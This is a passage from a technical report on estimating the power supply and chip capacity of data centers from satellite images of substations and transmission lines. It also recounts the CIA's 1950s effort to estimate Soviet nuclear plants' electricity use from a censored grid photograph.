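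Each line or transformer joins the busbars through a breaker bay, a strip of equipment with a circuit breaker in the middle and usually a disconnect switch on each side. A disconnect switch opens a visible gap in the circuit so crews can work safely. The bays repeat at regular intervals, so an analyst can use them to count circuits. An empty bay, with a foundation but no equipment, suggests the owner has left room for another circuit.

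The transformers are the heaviest objects in the yard. A large one is a rectangular steel tank full of oil, with porcelain or polymer bushings (insulated terminals) sticking out of the top. Radiators, which are banks of thin metal fins that cool the oil, stand along its sides and often have fans. Concrete walls may separate the transformers to stop a fire from spreading. Because a transformer connects two voltages, it usually stands between a section of the yard with widely spaced equipment and one with smaller equipment placed closer together.

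A switchyard has the same gantries, busbars and breakers as a substation but no main transformers. It may still contain small transformers that power its own lights and controls or measure voltage, so an analyst needs to judge the size of any transformers they see. An analyst who finds only a switchyard should keep looking, because the transformers that serve the customer must be somewhere else, often at the far end of a short line.

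For *Systematic Component-Level Characterization of Electricity Transmission Infrastructure for Space Weather Risk Assessment*, Bor, Oughton and colleagues (2024) wanted to know which American transformers a solar storm might damage. The utilities' own data was confidential, so they labeled 52,273 pieces of equipment at 1,313 high-voltage substations by eye, using satellite and low-altitude images and, where possible, Google Street View. These included 7,949 transformers, about six per substation, and 20,794 circuit breakers, about sixteen per substation. At Jackson Road, a substation in Indiana, they could distinguish the 345, 138 and 69 kV sections of the yard.

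One person labeled each substation, and experts then reviewed a sample in two workshops. Their corrections are a useful list of what people get wrong:

- The labelers mistook banks of three single-phase transformers for one three-phase transformer. High-voltage power travels on three wires, or phases, and a large station may use a separate tank for each. Someone who treats the three tanks as three complete transformers will badly overestimate the capacity.
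- They confused transformers with reactors, which are coils that help control voltage. Some reactors sit in oil-filled tanks with radiators and look much like transformers. The best clue is the wiring, since a reactor connects to only one voltage.
- They sometimes assigned the wrong voltage in yards with several voltage levels.
- They provisionally labeled two kinds of object as circuit breakers that turned out to be disconnect switches and lightning arresters.

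Bor and colleagues note that even a perfect image doesn't show whether a breaker is open or closed, or how the windings inside a transformer are connected. A photograph of a complete substation therefore doesn't prove that it is carrying power. The owner may also put the whole substation inside a building, as is common in China and the Gulf.

### Judging the voltage

Higher voltages need larger gaps because electricity can jump through air. Bor and colleagues therefore estimated voltage from the spacing between the busbars of different phases and from the length of the insulators, the strings of discs that hold a live wire away from its steel support.

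In typical American practice, the busbars of neighboring phases are roughly 2.5 meters apart at 138 kV, 4.5 meters at 345 kV and 7.5 meters at 500 kV. In a 50-centimeter image those gaps are 5, 9 and 15 pixels, so an analyst has a good chance of telling the three voltages apart. Insulators are harder to measure. A string is only about 1.2 meters long at 138 kV and 3.5 meters at 500 kV, and on most towers it hangs straight down, so its length isn't visible from directly overhead. Bor and colleagues estimated the length from the string's shadow, or counted the discs where they had a close enough picture.

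A line's right-of-way is another clue, and in forest it is the only one visible in free images. In the United States, it is about 30 meters wide for a 138 kV line, 45 meters for 345 kV and 60 meters for 500 kV. Two lines side by side also need more width, so a wide right-of-way can mean either a high voltage or several circuits.

Tower form also suggests a line's voltage, since single poles and H-shaped pairs of poles are common at the lower transmission voltages and steel lattice towers at the higher ones. Towers are about 20 to 120 meters tall, so their shadows are easy to measure if the analyst knows the date and time of the image. Each circuit normally uses three sets of wires, so a tower with six sets normally carries two circuits.

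These visible features give only an estimate of voltage. Bor and colleagues stress that a line in polluted air or at high altitude needs longer insulators for the same voltage. Owners also sometimes fit better insulation and raise the voltage without changing the spacing. When the team sorted circuit breakers by apparent size, the voltage bands overlapped (115–230 kV, 230–500 kV and 345–765 kV). An analyst can usually tell a 138 kV yard from a 500 kV one, but should be less sure about 230 and 345 kV. The most reliable check is to follow the line to a station whose voltage is already known.

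### Tracing each line to both ends

A substation next to a suspicious building may not supply it, which the Federation lists among the main difficulties of the method. Analysts identified three substations around xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis, and an annotated satellite image published by the local utility confirmed two of them. One of those two was an existing utility substation to the northeast, from which xAI drew only 8 MW. Counting its whole capacity could have overstated the data center's power supply, while omitting it would have missed only those 8 MW.

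To find out whom a substation serves, an analyst starts at a gantry and follows the line from tower to tower until it reaches another station. The wires should continue in the same direction after crossing another line. Where lines share towers, the analyst has to check at the next junction which circuit goes where. The analyst then has to repeat this process for every line on the low-voltage side.

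A substation probably has a single customer if its only outgoing lines lead to one industrial site, as with the main substation for Hyperion. If several smaller lines lead to towns or other factories, the substation is shared, and only part of its capacity is available to the suspected data center. If the lines lead to rows of solar panels or wind turbines, the substation probably belongs to a power plant.

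Tracing rules out many false leads, but it can't settle every case. In a city, a substation's feeders may all run underground, which makes a shared substation look like a dedicated one. Images taken during construction sometimes help because the open trenches show which way the cables run.

Open maps speed up the tracing if the analyst allows for their gaps. Lines in OpenStreetMap rarely end exactly at a substation, so *SPARC* connected every line to the substations within 2 kilometers of it to keep the European grid from appearing fragmented. But a large search distance can also attach a line to a neighbor's substation, so an analyst should check the last few hundred meters of any important line by eye.

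If a transmission line ends where OpenStreetMap shows no substation, a verifier has good reason to buy a high-resolution image of that spot. Bor and colleagues combined OpenStreetMap's substations with a separate American map of transmission lines to model the grid around Tennessee. They found 26 places where a line ended with no mapped substation within 1,500 meters, usually because volunteers had not mapped the one there.

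### The order of construction and dating the works

A substation usually starts as cleared and leveled ground with an access road. Concrete foundations and cable trenches come next, followed by a small control building, the gantries and the busbars. The breakers and transformers tend to arrive late because they are expensive and the site has to be ready for them. A new line starts with clearing, then gets tower foundations, towers and finally wires. In the early months, a future substation looks like any other building site, and the power line right-of-way leading to it may be the best clue to its purpose.

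Data centers are built in a similar sequence, which the Federation lists as site clearing, foundations, steel framing, roofing and cladding, cooling equipment and substations, and finally commissioning. Because substations come so late, searching only for finished ones would give little warning. However, the utility may start work on its line and substation yard much earlier.

An analyst dates each stage of construction to the period between the last image without it and the first image with it. The Federation did this for a 100 MW data center that the company Khazna is building in Ajman, United Arab Emirates. On May 3, 2024, a sharp image showed only two fenced construction yards and some temporary storage. On October 14, a free Sentinel-2 image showed the outline of the site and a dark line across it. A sharp image from November 16 showed that the line was the beginning of a paved road.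 The free image was enough to establish that construction had begun, but the analyst needed the sharper one to identify the road.

The two sharp images were more than six months apart, so on their own they would have dated the start of work very loosely. In a dry climate, Sentinel-2 can narrow the date of a clearing to a week or two. A transformer is too small to date this way, so its delivery date will often be uncertain by months.

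Images are still a better guide to progress than announcements. Khazna reported on April 21, 2025, that the steel structures at Ajman were complete. An image from April 3 showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in late August. The company may have meant something different by "steel structures", but a verifier who relied on its statement would have expected the site to need power months too early.

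### Searching by machine

People can't examine images of a whole country in detail, so researchers have trained computer models to search the images first. The largest public test for finding substations uses a dataset of Sentinel-2 images from more than 27,000 locations, most of which have a substation. TransitionZero, a nonprofit that publishes energy data, assembled the dataset from OpenStreetMap and the free satellite archive. Each image is 228 pixels on a side and covers about 5.2 square kilometers. Most locations have four or five images from different dates.

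Jindgar and Lindsay trained three kinds of model to mark every pixel that belongs to a substation, using about 22,000 of these locations for training and the other 5,000 for testing. They scored the results by intersection over union (IoU), the area where the model's outline and the true outline overlap divided by the area that either of them covers, so a perfect outline scores 1.

They also tested whether repeat images help. In the best method, the model processes each of four images separately, keeps the strongest response to each visual feature across the four dates, and draws one outline from the result. The gain was small for the best model, SWIN, whose score rose from 0.55 to 0.58, and larger for the two weaker models, whose scores rose from 0.41 to 0.48 and from 0.36 to 0.41. Averaging the images into one gave SWIN a score of 0.56. *GEO-Bench-2* (Simumba, Lehmann and colleagues, 2025)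 uses the same images in a standard test of satellite models, but merges them into one cloud-free picture per site on the grounds that several dates are not needed in principle.

An IoU of 0.58 is better than it sounds, because small errors lower the score a lot at this resolution. A yard 100 meters square is only ten pixels wide, so an outline one pixel too small on every side would score 0.64, and it would still lead a verifier to the right place. The more serious problem is that IoU does not give the share of substations that the model misses completely, which is the number a verifier most needs. The score may also be a little too high, because SWIN was pretrained on another collection of satellite images that included substations, and some of the test sites could have been among them. When Jindgar and Lindsay trained it from scratch, it scored 0.48.

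False alarms look manageable. The best model wrongly marked something in fewer than 5 percent of 19,000 images without substations. Covering a country of 500,000 square kilometers takes about 96,000 images of the same size. If the 5 percent rate held there, the model would produce up to 4,800 false alarms, which a small team could check by eye. Most of the false alarms in the test covered fewer than 100 pixels, or one hectare. Ignoring marks below that size would remove them, but could also miss some small substations.

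Correct detections are a bigger burden. *SPARC* counted 20,085 transmission substations in the part of Europe it studied, and a good model would find most of them each time it ran. A verifier can cut this number by running the model on images from two different years and keeping only the new detections. This removes the old substations, but not the false alarms that appear only in the later year. It can also miss an old substation that has gained two transformers, because the yard may look the same at 10-meter resolution.

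Finding power lines requires sharper images. In *GridTracer*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2021) split the task into recognizing towers and working out which ones are connected. They also released 263 square kilometers of labeled images for others to train on. The 2026 tower detector mentioned earlier was trained on 1,575 satellite images containing 2,577 towers. On its own test images, it reached an average precision of 92 percent, a measure that combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of real towers found. On large real scenes, its rate of correct detection was lower, at 88 percent in Google Earth images and 76 percent in images from Gaofen-7, a Chinese mapping satellite.

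Even if one tower in four is missed, a line can still be traced, because its towers stand in a row and the gaps are easy to fill. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing three particular towers in a row would be 0.24³, or about 1.4 percent. But misses probably cluster where the background is confusing, such as in steep forest, so a traced line is most likely to break there.

Development Seed, a mapping company, used both a model and professional mappers to map high-voltage grids for the World Bank. The model estimated the chance that each small image, at about 50 centimeters per pixel, contained a tower. It could process hundreds of thousands of images an hour. The mappers then looked at the images likely to contain towers and traced the lines. The company did not expect the model to be very accurate. High accuracy wasn't necessary because the model was there to reduce how much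 empty land the mappers had to look at.

Counting the equipment inside a substation is the least reliable part of machine detection so far. In *Comparing Object Detection Models for Electrical Substation Component Mapping*, Bansal, Mody and colleagues (2025) trained 16 detectors on 1,389 labeled images of American substations. The best model, RF-DETR Large, had a mean average precision of 0.881 across four types of equipment when a detection counted as correct if its box had an IoU (shared area divided by combined area) of at least 0.5 with the true box. Under a stricter standard for box position, it scored 0.632. The test images contained only 61 transformers, so these scores are uncertain.

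Transformers, the parts that matter most for estimating power, were the hardest to detect. Average precision across all 16 models was 0.347 for transformers and 0.528 for circuit breakers. Bansal and colleagues attribute this to transformers' small size and varied appearance.

The same team then ran a detector on 11,085 substations across the United States, and the results were much worse than the headline score would suggest. The detector was YOLOv8-Small, a weaker model that had scored 0.623. The images came from a government aerial survey with a resolution of about 60 centimeters, and each covered a square only 150 meters wide, so the edges of a large yard could fall outside it. The model found a median of one piece of equipment per substation, and no transformers in at least half of the images. Bor and colleagues had counted an average of six transformers per substation by hand. Their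 substations were larger than most, but that can't explain why the model found no transformers in so many yards.

A verifier could reasonably use software to choose which substations to examine more closely. A person still needs to count the transformers in a sharp image, because missing one of two identical units would halve the site's estimated capacity.

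## Estimating a facility's demand from its substation and lines

An analyst who has counted a site's transformers and traced its lines can estimate the most power the site could draw from the grid. Power passes through the upstream grid, then the lines, then the transformers, so whichever of these has the least capacity limits the site's demand. The arithmetic is simple, but several of the inputs can't be seen from above, and a wrong guess about one of them can change the estimate by 40 percent or more.

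### From volts and amperes to megawatts

The quoted voltage of a three-wire line, V, is the voltage between any two of the wires. Between one wire and the ground, the voltage is smaller by a factor of √3. If each wire carries a current I, the three together carry 3 × (V/√3) × I, which simplifies to

S = √3 × V × I

With V in kilovolts and I in thousands of amperes, S is in MVA. A 345 kV circuit that can carry 3,000 amperes has a capacity of 1.732 × 345 × 3, or 1,793 MVA. This matches the typical limit for a 345 kV circuit that Tackett (2023) presented to Texas grid planners in *Discussion of Legacy, 765 kV, and HVDC Bulk Transmission*.

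The useful power, P, in megawatts, is

P = S × power factor

The power factor is the share of the MVA that does useful work. For a data center it should be close to 1, since rules like Ameren's require 0.95 or above. Zahedi and colleagues report that California's grid operator wants at least 0.97 from a load whose current lags its voltage. An analyst who assumes 0.95 will therefore underestimate the useful power by at most about 5 percent, which is small compared with the other errors in this calculation.

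### How much a line can carry

Current heats a line's wires, which makes them expand and sag toward the ground. Too much heat also weakens them permanently. A line's thermal limit is the highest current it can carry without sagging too low or overheating. The limit depends on the weather but not on the line's length. One proposal submitted to PJM rates a 500 kV line in Virginia at 4,357 MVA in summer and 5,155 MVA in winter, 18 percent more. Another rates a 230 kV PJM line at 1,573 MVA in summer and 1,648 MVA in winter, only 5 percent more. The second increase is probably smaller because some modern wires can run at 200°C, and a cool day makes less difference to a wire that hot.

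A line's capacity depends far more on the type of wire than on the season. The Virginia State Corporation Commission's *Order for Notice and Hearing* (2025) describes new 230 kV lines for three data center campuses in Culpeper County. Each phase has two heat-resistant wires side by side, and each circuit can carry 1,573 MVA in summer, or about 3,950 amperes. An older 230 kV circuit with one ordinary wire per phase might carry 1,200 amperes, or 478 MVA. The new circuit has more than three times the capacity at the same voltage, and the towers could look similar. Paired wires usually hang about half a meter apart, so even an image with 30-centimeter resolution may not show them as two wires.

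A utility can also replace the wires on an existing line. One proposal to PJM would raise the capacity of several 230 kV lines in northern Virginia to at least 1,573 MVA and fit 4,000-ampere equipment in the substations at their ends. The substations need the new equipment because everything in the path carries the same current, so a single 1,200-ampere switch would limit the whole circuit to 478 MVA. An upgrade like this needs no new right-of-way, so an analyst comparing before-and-after images might see little change.

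Long lines can't carry their full thermal limit. A power line stores energy in the electric field between its wires and in the magnetic field around them. The electric field supplies reactive power, the out-of-step part of the flow that does no useful work, and the magnetic field absorbs it. The two effects balance at one particular level of flow, called the surge impedance loading (SIL):

SIL = V² / Z, where Z = √(L/C)

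L is the line's inductance per mile and C is its capacitance per mile. The surge impedance, Z, is about 380 ohms for a typical 230 kV line, which gives an SIL of 230² / 380, or 139 MW. Above the SIL, the line absorbs more reactive power than it supplies, and the voltage falls along its length. The angle between the voltages at the two ends also grows with distance, as in the earlier power-flow formula, and the line can become unstable if the angle is too large.

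Planners estimate a line's practical limit with the St. Clair curve, which gives safe loading as a multiple of the line's SIL. The multiple is about 3 for a 50-mile line, 1.3 for 200 miles and 1 for 300 miles. In the version Tackett uses, a line reaches its safe limit when the voltage drops by 5 percent from end to end or when the flow reaches 70 percent of the theoretical maximum, whichever comes first. A 200-mile, 345 kV line with an SIL of 390 MW has a safe limit of 507 MW, although its wires could typically carry 1,793 MVA.

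The table gives typical values. The limits at 50 and 300 miles for 230 kV and above come from University of Utah lecture notes, and those for 138 kV are calculated from the same multiples. The thermal limits combine the examples above with Tackett's typical values.

| Voltage | SIL | Practical limit at 50 miles | Practical limit at 300 miles | Thermal limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 138 kV | About 50 MW | About 150 MW | About 50 MW | 287 MVA at 1,200 amperes |
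| 230 kV | 134–145 MW | 420 MW | 140 MW | 478 MVA at 1,200 amperes; 1,573 MVA with paired heat-resistant wires |
| 345 kV | 325–430 MW | 1,230 MW | 410 MW | 1,793 MVA |
| 500 kV | 850–1,075 MW | 3,000 MW | 1,000 MW | 2,744–4,357 MVA |
| 765 kV | 2,200–2,435 MW | 6,800 MW | 2,300 MW | 6,625 MVA |

Most lines built for a single data center, such as the new 5.2- and 3.7-mile lines in Culpeper County, are short enough for the thermal limit to apply. But the relevant distance is from the site to the nearest strong source of power, such as a large power plant or a major transmission substation. If a 4-mile spur branches off a 230 kV line 150 miles from any such source, the site may be able to draw only about 200 MW through that line, however thick the spur's wires are. Capacitors or extra substations along a long line can raise its limit, so an analyst should look for those too.

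### How much a transformer can carry

A transformer's rating, in MVA, is the most power it can carry continuously without overheating. Many large transformers have three ratings because they have three levels of cooling. Prolec GE Waukesha (2024), an American manufacturer, gives its standard configuration as ONAN/ONAF/ONAF. In ONAN ("oil natural, air natural") cooling, warm oil rises and circulates through the radiators by itself, and the surrounding air cools them. In ONAF cooling, fans blow air over the radiators. ONAF appears twice because the transformer has two sets of fans, which switch on one after the other. Each set typically adds about a third of the rating without fans, so a transformer that can carry 120 MVA without fans can carry 160 MVA with one set running and 200 MVA with both.

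Documents don't always specify which of these ratings they give. The highest one is appropriate for a site that runs at a steady high load. An analyst who finds "120 MVA" in a tender and doesn't realize it is the rating without fans will underestimate the transformer's capacity by 40 percent.

An image can show how many transformers there are, whether each is a single three-phase unit or part of a bank of three, and sometimes whether the radiators have fans. It can't show the rating, which is stamped on a metal plate on the side of the tank, and the tank's size is a poor guide to it. In transformers of similar design, the rating grows with roughly the fourth power of the length, so doubling the rating makes the tank only about 19 percent longer. In an image with 50-centimeter pixels, an 8-meter tank is 16 pixels long and one with twice the rating is 19, and radiators hide some of the edges.

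Counting radiators isn't a reliable way to estimate a transformer's rating either. Prolec GE Waukesha chooses the number of radiators and the type of fan partly to meet a guaranteed noise level, so a quiet transformer near houses could have more radiators than a louder one with the same rating.

A better approach is to find out which transformer sizes the local utility buys. Dominion Energy, the main utility in Virginia, plans 112 MVA transformers for all four of the new Culpeper substations. Its application to supply data centers in Loudoun County, *DTC 230 kV Line Loop and DTC Substation* (2021), calls for both 112 MVA and 84 MVA units. An analyst looking at a similar yard in Virginia could therefore choose between two likely ratings rather than a continuous range. Equipment tenders and manufacturers' customer lists may show which sizes utilities buy in other countries.

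A transformer can sometimes carry more than the highest rating on its plate. That rating assumes an average air temperature of 30°C over the day, so a transformer in a cold climate can carry more. PJM's *Guide for Determination of Power Transformer Load Capability Ratings* also allows emergency loading for up to four hours, as long as the hottest part of the winding stays below 180°C and the load within 200 percent of the plate rating. One such emergency may use up as much as 5 percent of the insulation's life. A utility that relies on emergency ratings can plan for a somewhat higher load than the plate ratings.

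How much load a transformer can carry also depends on how the load varies over the day, because the oil takes hours to heat up. A transformer that serves homes can exceed its plate rating during the evening peak and cool down overnight. A data center's demand is much flatter, so its transformers have less time to cool, and the plate rating is probably closer to the true limit than it is at an ordinary substation.

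### Firm capacity and redundancy

Under the N-1 rule, a substation with n identical transformers, each rated R, has a firm capacity of (n − 1) × R. If the transformers differ in size, the analyst subtracts the largest rating from the total. The same rule applies to the lines.

This assumes that one failure removes only one transformer or line. Whether it does depends on how the busbars and breakers connect them. *Substation Components* (Sheikh, 2025) covers the common layouts. The simplest is a single bus, where every circuit joins one busbar through its own breaker and a fault on the busbar cuts off the whole site. A main-and-transfer layout adds a second busbar so that crews can service a breaker without disconnecting its circuit. A ring bus, which Ameren requires as a minimum, connects the circuits in a loop. When one circuit fails, the breakers on either side of it open and the other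 circuits keep working.

Two layouts cost more and are harder to interrupt. In breaker-and-a-half, two main busbars have rows of three breakers between them, and each row serves two circuits. In double-breaker, each circuit connects to both busbars through a separate breaker. In both layouts, losing one busbar disconnects no circuits. An analyst can get an idea of the layout by dividing the number of breakers by the number of circuits, which gives about 1 for a single bus or a ring, 1.5 for breaker-and-a-half and 2 for double-breaker.

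A result below 1 suggests that some circuits share a position on the busbars. Dominion Energy planned a ring of four breakers for its Loudoun County substation, with two lines and five transformers. The ring has only four positions, so some transformers have to share. Unless each transformer has its own switch that can isolate it automatically, a single fault could disconnect two or three at once, and the analyst should subtract all of them.

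Some data centers go beyond N-1 and duplicate the whole supply, an arrangement called 2N. Either half can then carry the full load alone, so the usable capacity is half of the total. Mission Critical's *Sentinel Data Centers Completes North Carolina's First Dedicated Substation for Multi-Tenant Facility* describes a 100 kV substation that supports up to 50 MW with a 2N arrangement, fed by lines from two different utility stations. The engineering firm HDR recommends two independent supplies for a typical 100 MW data center.

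Duplication can greatly change an estimate. Salas O'Brien's *Data Center Substation* describes a 672 MVA substation in Indiana that serves two data centers through twelve 56 MVA transformers and two 138 kV lines. Under N-1, its firm transformer capacity would be 616 MVA. The engineers describe its reliability as "Nx2", and if this means full duplication, the usable capacity is 336 MVA. The equipment would look the same from above in both cases.

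Other data centers need less redundancy than N-1. Under a flexible connection, the customer agrees to cut its demand or switch to its own power supply when the grid is short of capacity, and in return the utility lets it draw more than the firm capacity the rest of the time. Camus (2025), working with Princeton University and the company encoord, modeled such connections at six candidate sites in one utility's territory and calculated how much firm capacity was available each hour. A government running a secret site might accept interruptions without such a contract, since a training run can resume from its last saved state. The firm capacity is therefore the upper limit on demand only if the customer wants uninterrupted power; otherwise the limit is the total capacity.

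### Upstream supply

A substation can have ample transformers and lines and still be short of power, because the grid supplying it also has limits. If both of a site's lines come from the same station, the site can't draw more than that station's transformers can deliver after supplying its other customers. Images can help analysts count those transformers. Analysts have to take the other customers' demand from a transmission plan or estimate it, and it is often the least certain number in the calculation.

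The capacity of a site's lines can overstate its demand when those lines also supply other substations. Utilities often supply a new substation by cutting an existing line and bringing both ends into the site, as Dominion Energy proposed in Loudoun County. The site then has two connections, but power for other substations still flows through them. The lines in Culpeper County will form part of a loop that serves three campuses, so an analyst who assigned the full 1,573 MVA to each campus would count the same capacity three times.

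Utilities may also limit how many megawatts a single failure can disconnect, to protect the rest of the grid from a sudden change in load. Such a limit can keep a site's demand below the total capacity of its equipment, and images would not show that the limit exists.

### A worked example

Suppose a satellite image shows four three-phase transformers in a yard beside several large windowless buildings. Two 230 kV circuits arrive on separate rows of towers, and no lines leave for other customers. The analyst estimates from the utility's past tenders that each transformer is rated at 200 MVA with all its fans running. The wires look like an older type that carries 1,200 amperes. The transmission plan suggests the upstream grid can spare 800 MW for the site, even after the worst single failure on that grid.

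The transformers have a total capacity of 800 MVA. If one fails, the other three can carry 600 MVA. With a power factor of 0.95, this comes to

600 × 0.95 = 570 MW

Each line can carry

√3 × 230 × 1.2 = 478 MVA

If one line fails, the site has to run on the other, which can deliver

478 × 0.95 = 454 MW

The lines set the ceiling at 454 MW, the smallest of the three limits. With only three transformers, the firm capacity would be 400 MVA, or 380 MW, and the transformers would set the ceiling. The fourth transformer raises the ceiling by 74 MW and gives the transformers more capacity than the lines can supply. The owner may have bought it to make full use of the lines, or may be planning a third line.

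Dividing the ceiling by the peak PUE gives the IT power. With a peak PUE of 1.4, it is 454 / 1.4 = 324 MW, and with 1.2 it is 454 / 1.2 = 378 MW.

The last step is to divide by the power each chip needs. A server with eight H100s has a rated power of 10.2 kilowatts, according to Parshall, or 1.28 kilowatts per chip. Epoch AI adds 14 percent for other computing equipment in the building, such as network switches, for a total of about 1.45 kilowatts per chip. The site could therefore support about 220,000 to 260,000 H100s.

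An operator could fit in more chips by planning for actual power use instead of the rated maximum. Parshall estimates that H100 servers use about 80 percent of their rated power. At that level, the same supply could power 280,000 to 330,000 chips, though the operator would need a way to keep them from all reaching full power at once.

### Changing one assumption at a time

Each row of this table changes one assumption in the example and keeps the others. The chip counts are for H100s, except in the last row.

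| Change | Ceiling on demand | Set by | IT power | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 454 MW | Lines | 324–378 MW | 220,000–260,000 |
| Power factor is 1, not 0.95 | 478 MW | Lines | 341–398 MW | 240,000–270,000 |
| Lines are 138 kV | 272 MW | Lines | 195–227 MW | 130,000–160,000 |
| Lines are 345 kV | 570 MW | Transformers | 407–475 MW | 280,000–330,000 |
| Lines have paired heat-resistant wires (1,573 MVA) | 570 MW | Transformers | 407–475 MW | 280,000–330,000 |
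| Transformers are 120 MVA | 342 MW | Transformers | 244–285 MW | 170,000–200,000 |
| Transformers are 300 MVA | 454 MW | Lines | 324–378 MW | 220,000–260,000 |
| Owner requires full duplication | 380 MW | Transformers | 271–317 MW | 190,000–220,000 |
| Owner accepts interruptions | 760 MW | Transformers | 543–633 MW | 370,000–440,000 |
| Chips are a newer generation | 454 MW | Lines | 324–378 MW | 360,000–500,000 H100-equivalents |

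An analyst can easily mistake 230 kV for 345 kV in an image, but the error changes the ceiling by only a quarter here, because the transformers become the limit. For the same reason, the much stronger wires, which more than triple the capacity of each line, have no further effect. Raising the transformer rating to 300 MVA doesn't change the result. Errors in the other direction aren't limited in this way, because if any part of the supply is weaker than the analyst thinks and has the lowest capacity, the ceiling falls to that capacity.

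With full duplication, each half of the site has one line and two transformers. The two transformers can deliver 380 MW, which is less than the line can, so the ceiling is 380 MW. The ceiling would be the same if the four transformers shared two positions on a ring bus, since one fault could then disconnect two of them. If the owner accepts interruptions, the site can use all four transformers and both lines. The ceiling is then the transformers' combined 760 MW, since the lines could deliver 908 MW together.

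The row for newer chips uses Parshall's figures for servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which need about 0.66 to 0.79 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, plus the same 14 percent. Real sites vary more than these figures do. The ratios given earlier for Colossus 2 and New Carlisle, 8.5 and 12.7 MW per 10,000 H100-equivalents, would put the site at 260,000 to 450,000 H100-equivalents.

Errors can also compound. If the owner accepts interruptions and has the newer chips, the site could support 600,000 to 840,000 H100-equivalents, around three times the original estimate. Nothing visible in the yard shows whether either condition holds, so an analyst who wants a narrower range may learn more from chip import records or the reliability of the owner's other sites than from a sharper image of the transformers.

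All of these figures are upper limits on grid supply, not measurements of use. The transformers in the example would look the same whether the buildings were full of chips or empty. Utilities also tend to build more than a site needs at first. Dominion Energy planned 476 MVA of transformers in Loudoun County for a projected load of 246 MVA, with lines that could each carry 1,574 MVA. A site that generates some of its own power can also have a total demand above the grid limit. A verifier who reports "454 MW" should therefore say that the grid connection could support up to that much uninterrupted demand, and state the assumptions behind the figure.

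### Land area as a shortcut

Substations of similar capacity can differ greatly in area, so area alone is an unreliable guide to a facility's power supply. Its advantage is that an analyst can measure it in a free 10-meter image without identifying any equipment. If capacity grew steadily with area, software could estimate the power supply of thousands of sites in an afternoon.

The four substations planned for Culpeper County will all have 112 MVA transformers, and their areas range only from 4.4 to 5.0 acres. Yet the largest, Mt. Pony, will have four circuit breakers, while the other three will have six each. Comparing stations of different types by area does not work at all. An engineering study for PJM describes a switching station on a plot of about 1,200 by 760 feet, or 21 acres. That is more than four times the size of Mt. Pony, even though a switching station needs no main transformers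 to supply a customer.

The land a substation needs depends heavily on how its equipment is insulated. An ordinary outdoor yard uses air, so the busbars need wide gaps between them. Gas-insulated switchgear is high-voltage switching equipment sealed in gas-filled metal enclosures, often inside a building. The gas insulates much better than air, so this equipment needs far less land, although the transformers remain about the same size. An analyst who applied a ratio of capacity to land area from American outdoor yards to a gas-insulated station would greatly underestimate its capacity. Gas-insulated stations are most attractive where land is expensive or the owner wants privacy.

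Yards also include space for future equipment. Dominion Energy designed its Loudoun County substation to grow from four high-voltage breakers to six, and from twelve outgoing circuits to as many as twenty-five. It also wanted to acquire a 160-foot right-of-way for the lines and clear only 100 feet at first, leaving room for a third circuit. The fenced area of such a site reflects the load the utility hopes to serve over the next decade as well as the present load. Drainage ponds, access roads and an awkwardly shaped plot can add land that has no electrical purpose.

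Area can still help an analyst decide which sites to examine first. A new 5-acre yard beside a large windowless building is a higher priority for high-resolution imaging than a small fenced enclosure. Once that image is available, the number of transformers and the line voltage are much better evidence of capacity, and area adds little.

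## How the CIA estimated the power supply of secret Soviet nuclear plants

The best documented attempt to measure hidden facilities by their grid connections is the CIA's effort in 1958 and 1959 to estimate how much electricity three secret nuclear sites in the Ural Mountains were using. Charles Reeves, an engineer who had once controlled the flow of power around Boston, made the estimates. *The Decryption of a Picture*, a 1967 article by his colleague Henry Lowenhaupt, describes the work. The article was secret until the CIA released it in 1994. An American spy plane later photographed the largest site, so the CIA could check one of Reeves's figures.

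### The problem and the two methods

A nuclear bomb can be made from uranium with an unusually high share of its lighter form, U-235. Soviet plants of the 1950s produced this uranium by gaseous diffusion, in which compressors force uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers. The lighter molecules pass slightly more easily, so each barrier raises the share of U-235 a little. The compressors run day and night and use so much electricity that the American plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, drew about 2,000 MW, according to Lowenhaupt's *Mission to Birch Woods*. For a given type of equipment, output is proportional to power, so the CIA could estimate how much bomb material a plant made if it knew the plant's power supply and efficiency.

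The most important of the three Urals sites was a diffusion plant at Verkh Neyvinsk, north of Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg). Kyshtym, farther south, made plutonium in reactors. The link between electricity supply and output was weaker there, because such reactors use electricity mainly to pump cooling water. The CIA did not yet know the purpose of the third site, near Nizhnyaya Tura in the north.

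The Soviet government had worked hard to hide all three. Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70* describes ten closed nuclear cities, which the state built in dense forest and left off its maps. Official papers called each city by another town's name and a number, so the city at Verkh Neyvinsk was Sverdlovsk-44. Workers had to promise not to name nearby rivers or towns, and aircraft were not allowed to fly over the cities. Planners moved the Kyshtym complex to a lakeside so that lake water could cool the reactors without cooling towers, which would have given off visible steam in winter.

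The Soviet government also classified information about the Urals grid and censored articles on it. The CIA's only thorough descriptions of the whole network were two reports written for the German general staff in 1944. But the plants needed hundreds of megawatts, and some of their supply lines ran for more than 100 kilometers outside the fences.

The CIA used two methods. Its economic analysts estimated how much electricity the region generated and subtracted what factories, railways and towns normally used, which should have left the nuclear sites' share. Reeves instead traced the flow of power along the lines to each site, a method that can give a figure for each site rather than only a regional total. According to Lowenhaupt, CIA managers doubted that either method, or both together, would produce reliable figures.

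### Reading a censored photograph

In August 1958 Reeves showed Lowenhaupt a picture of the Urals grid's control room in Sverdlovsk, from the July issue of *Ogonyok*, a Soviet illustrated magazine. A diagram covering one wall appeared to show the region's power stations, substations and lines. Censors had taped over the names and meters, and the magazine had cropped the edges. Neither man knew what the symbols meant, which voltages the diagram included or which way was north.

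Reeves started in the lower left corner of the photograph. He recognized the pattern of lines leaving one board there, because it matched a trade journal's diagram of the Kama hydroelectric station, near Perm. Soviet publications had reported two 220 kV lines from Kama to a substation called South, which served Sverdlovsk. Another 220 kV line reached South from the South Urals power station, by way of Chelyabinsk and Kamensk. Reeves followed these connections across the photograph and identified four more boards.

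Reeves could then test his reading against what a British delegation had seen in 1957 at two Urals power stations, one with five generators and the other with eight. The boards he had matched to those stations had five and eight of the symbols he took for generators. The diagram evidently ran from north on the left to south on the right, and it showed mainly 110 and 220 kV lines. The three nuclear sites were probably the large substations that no city needed.

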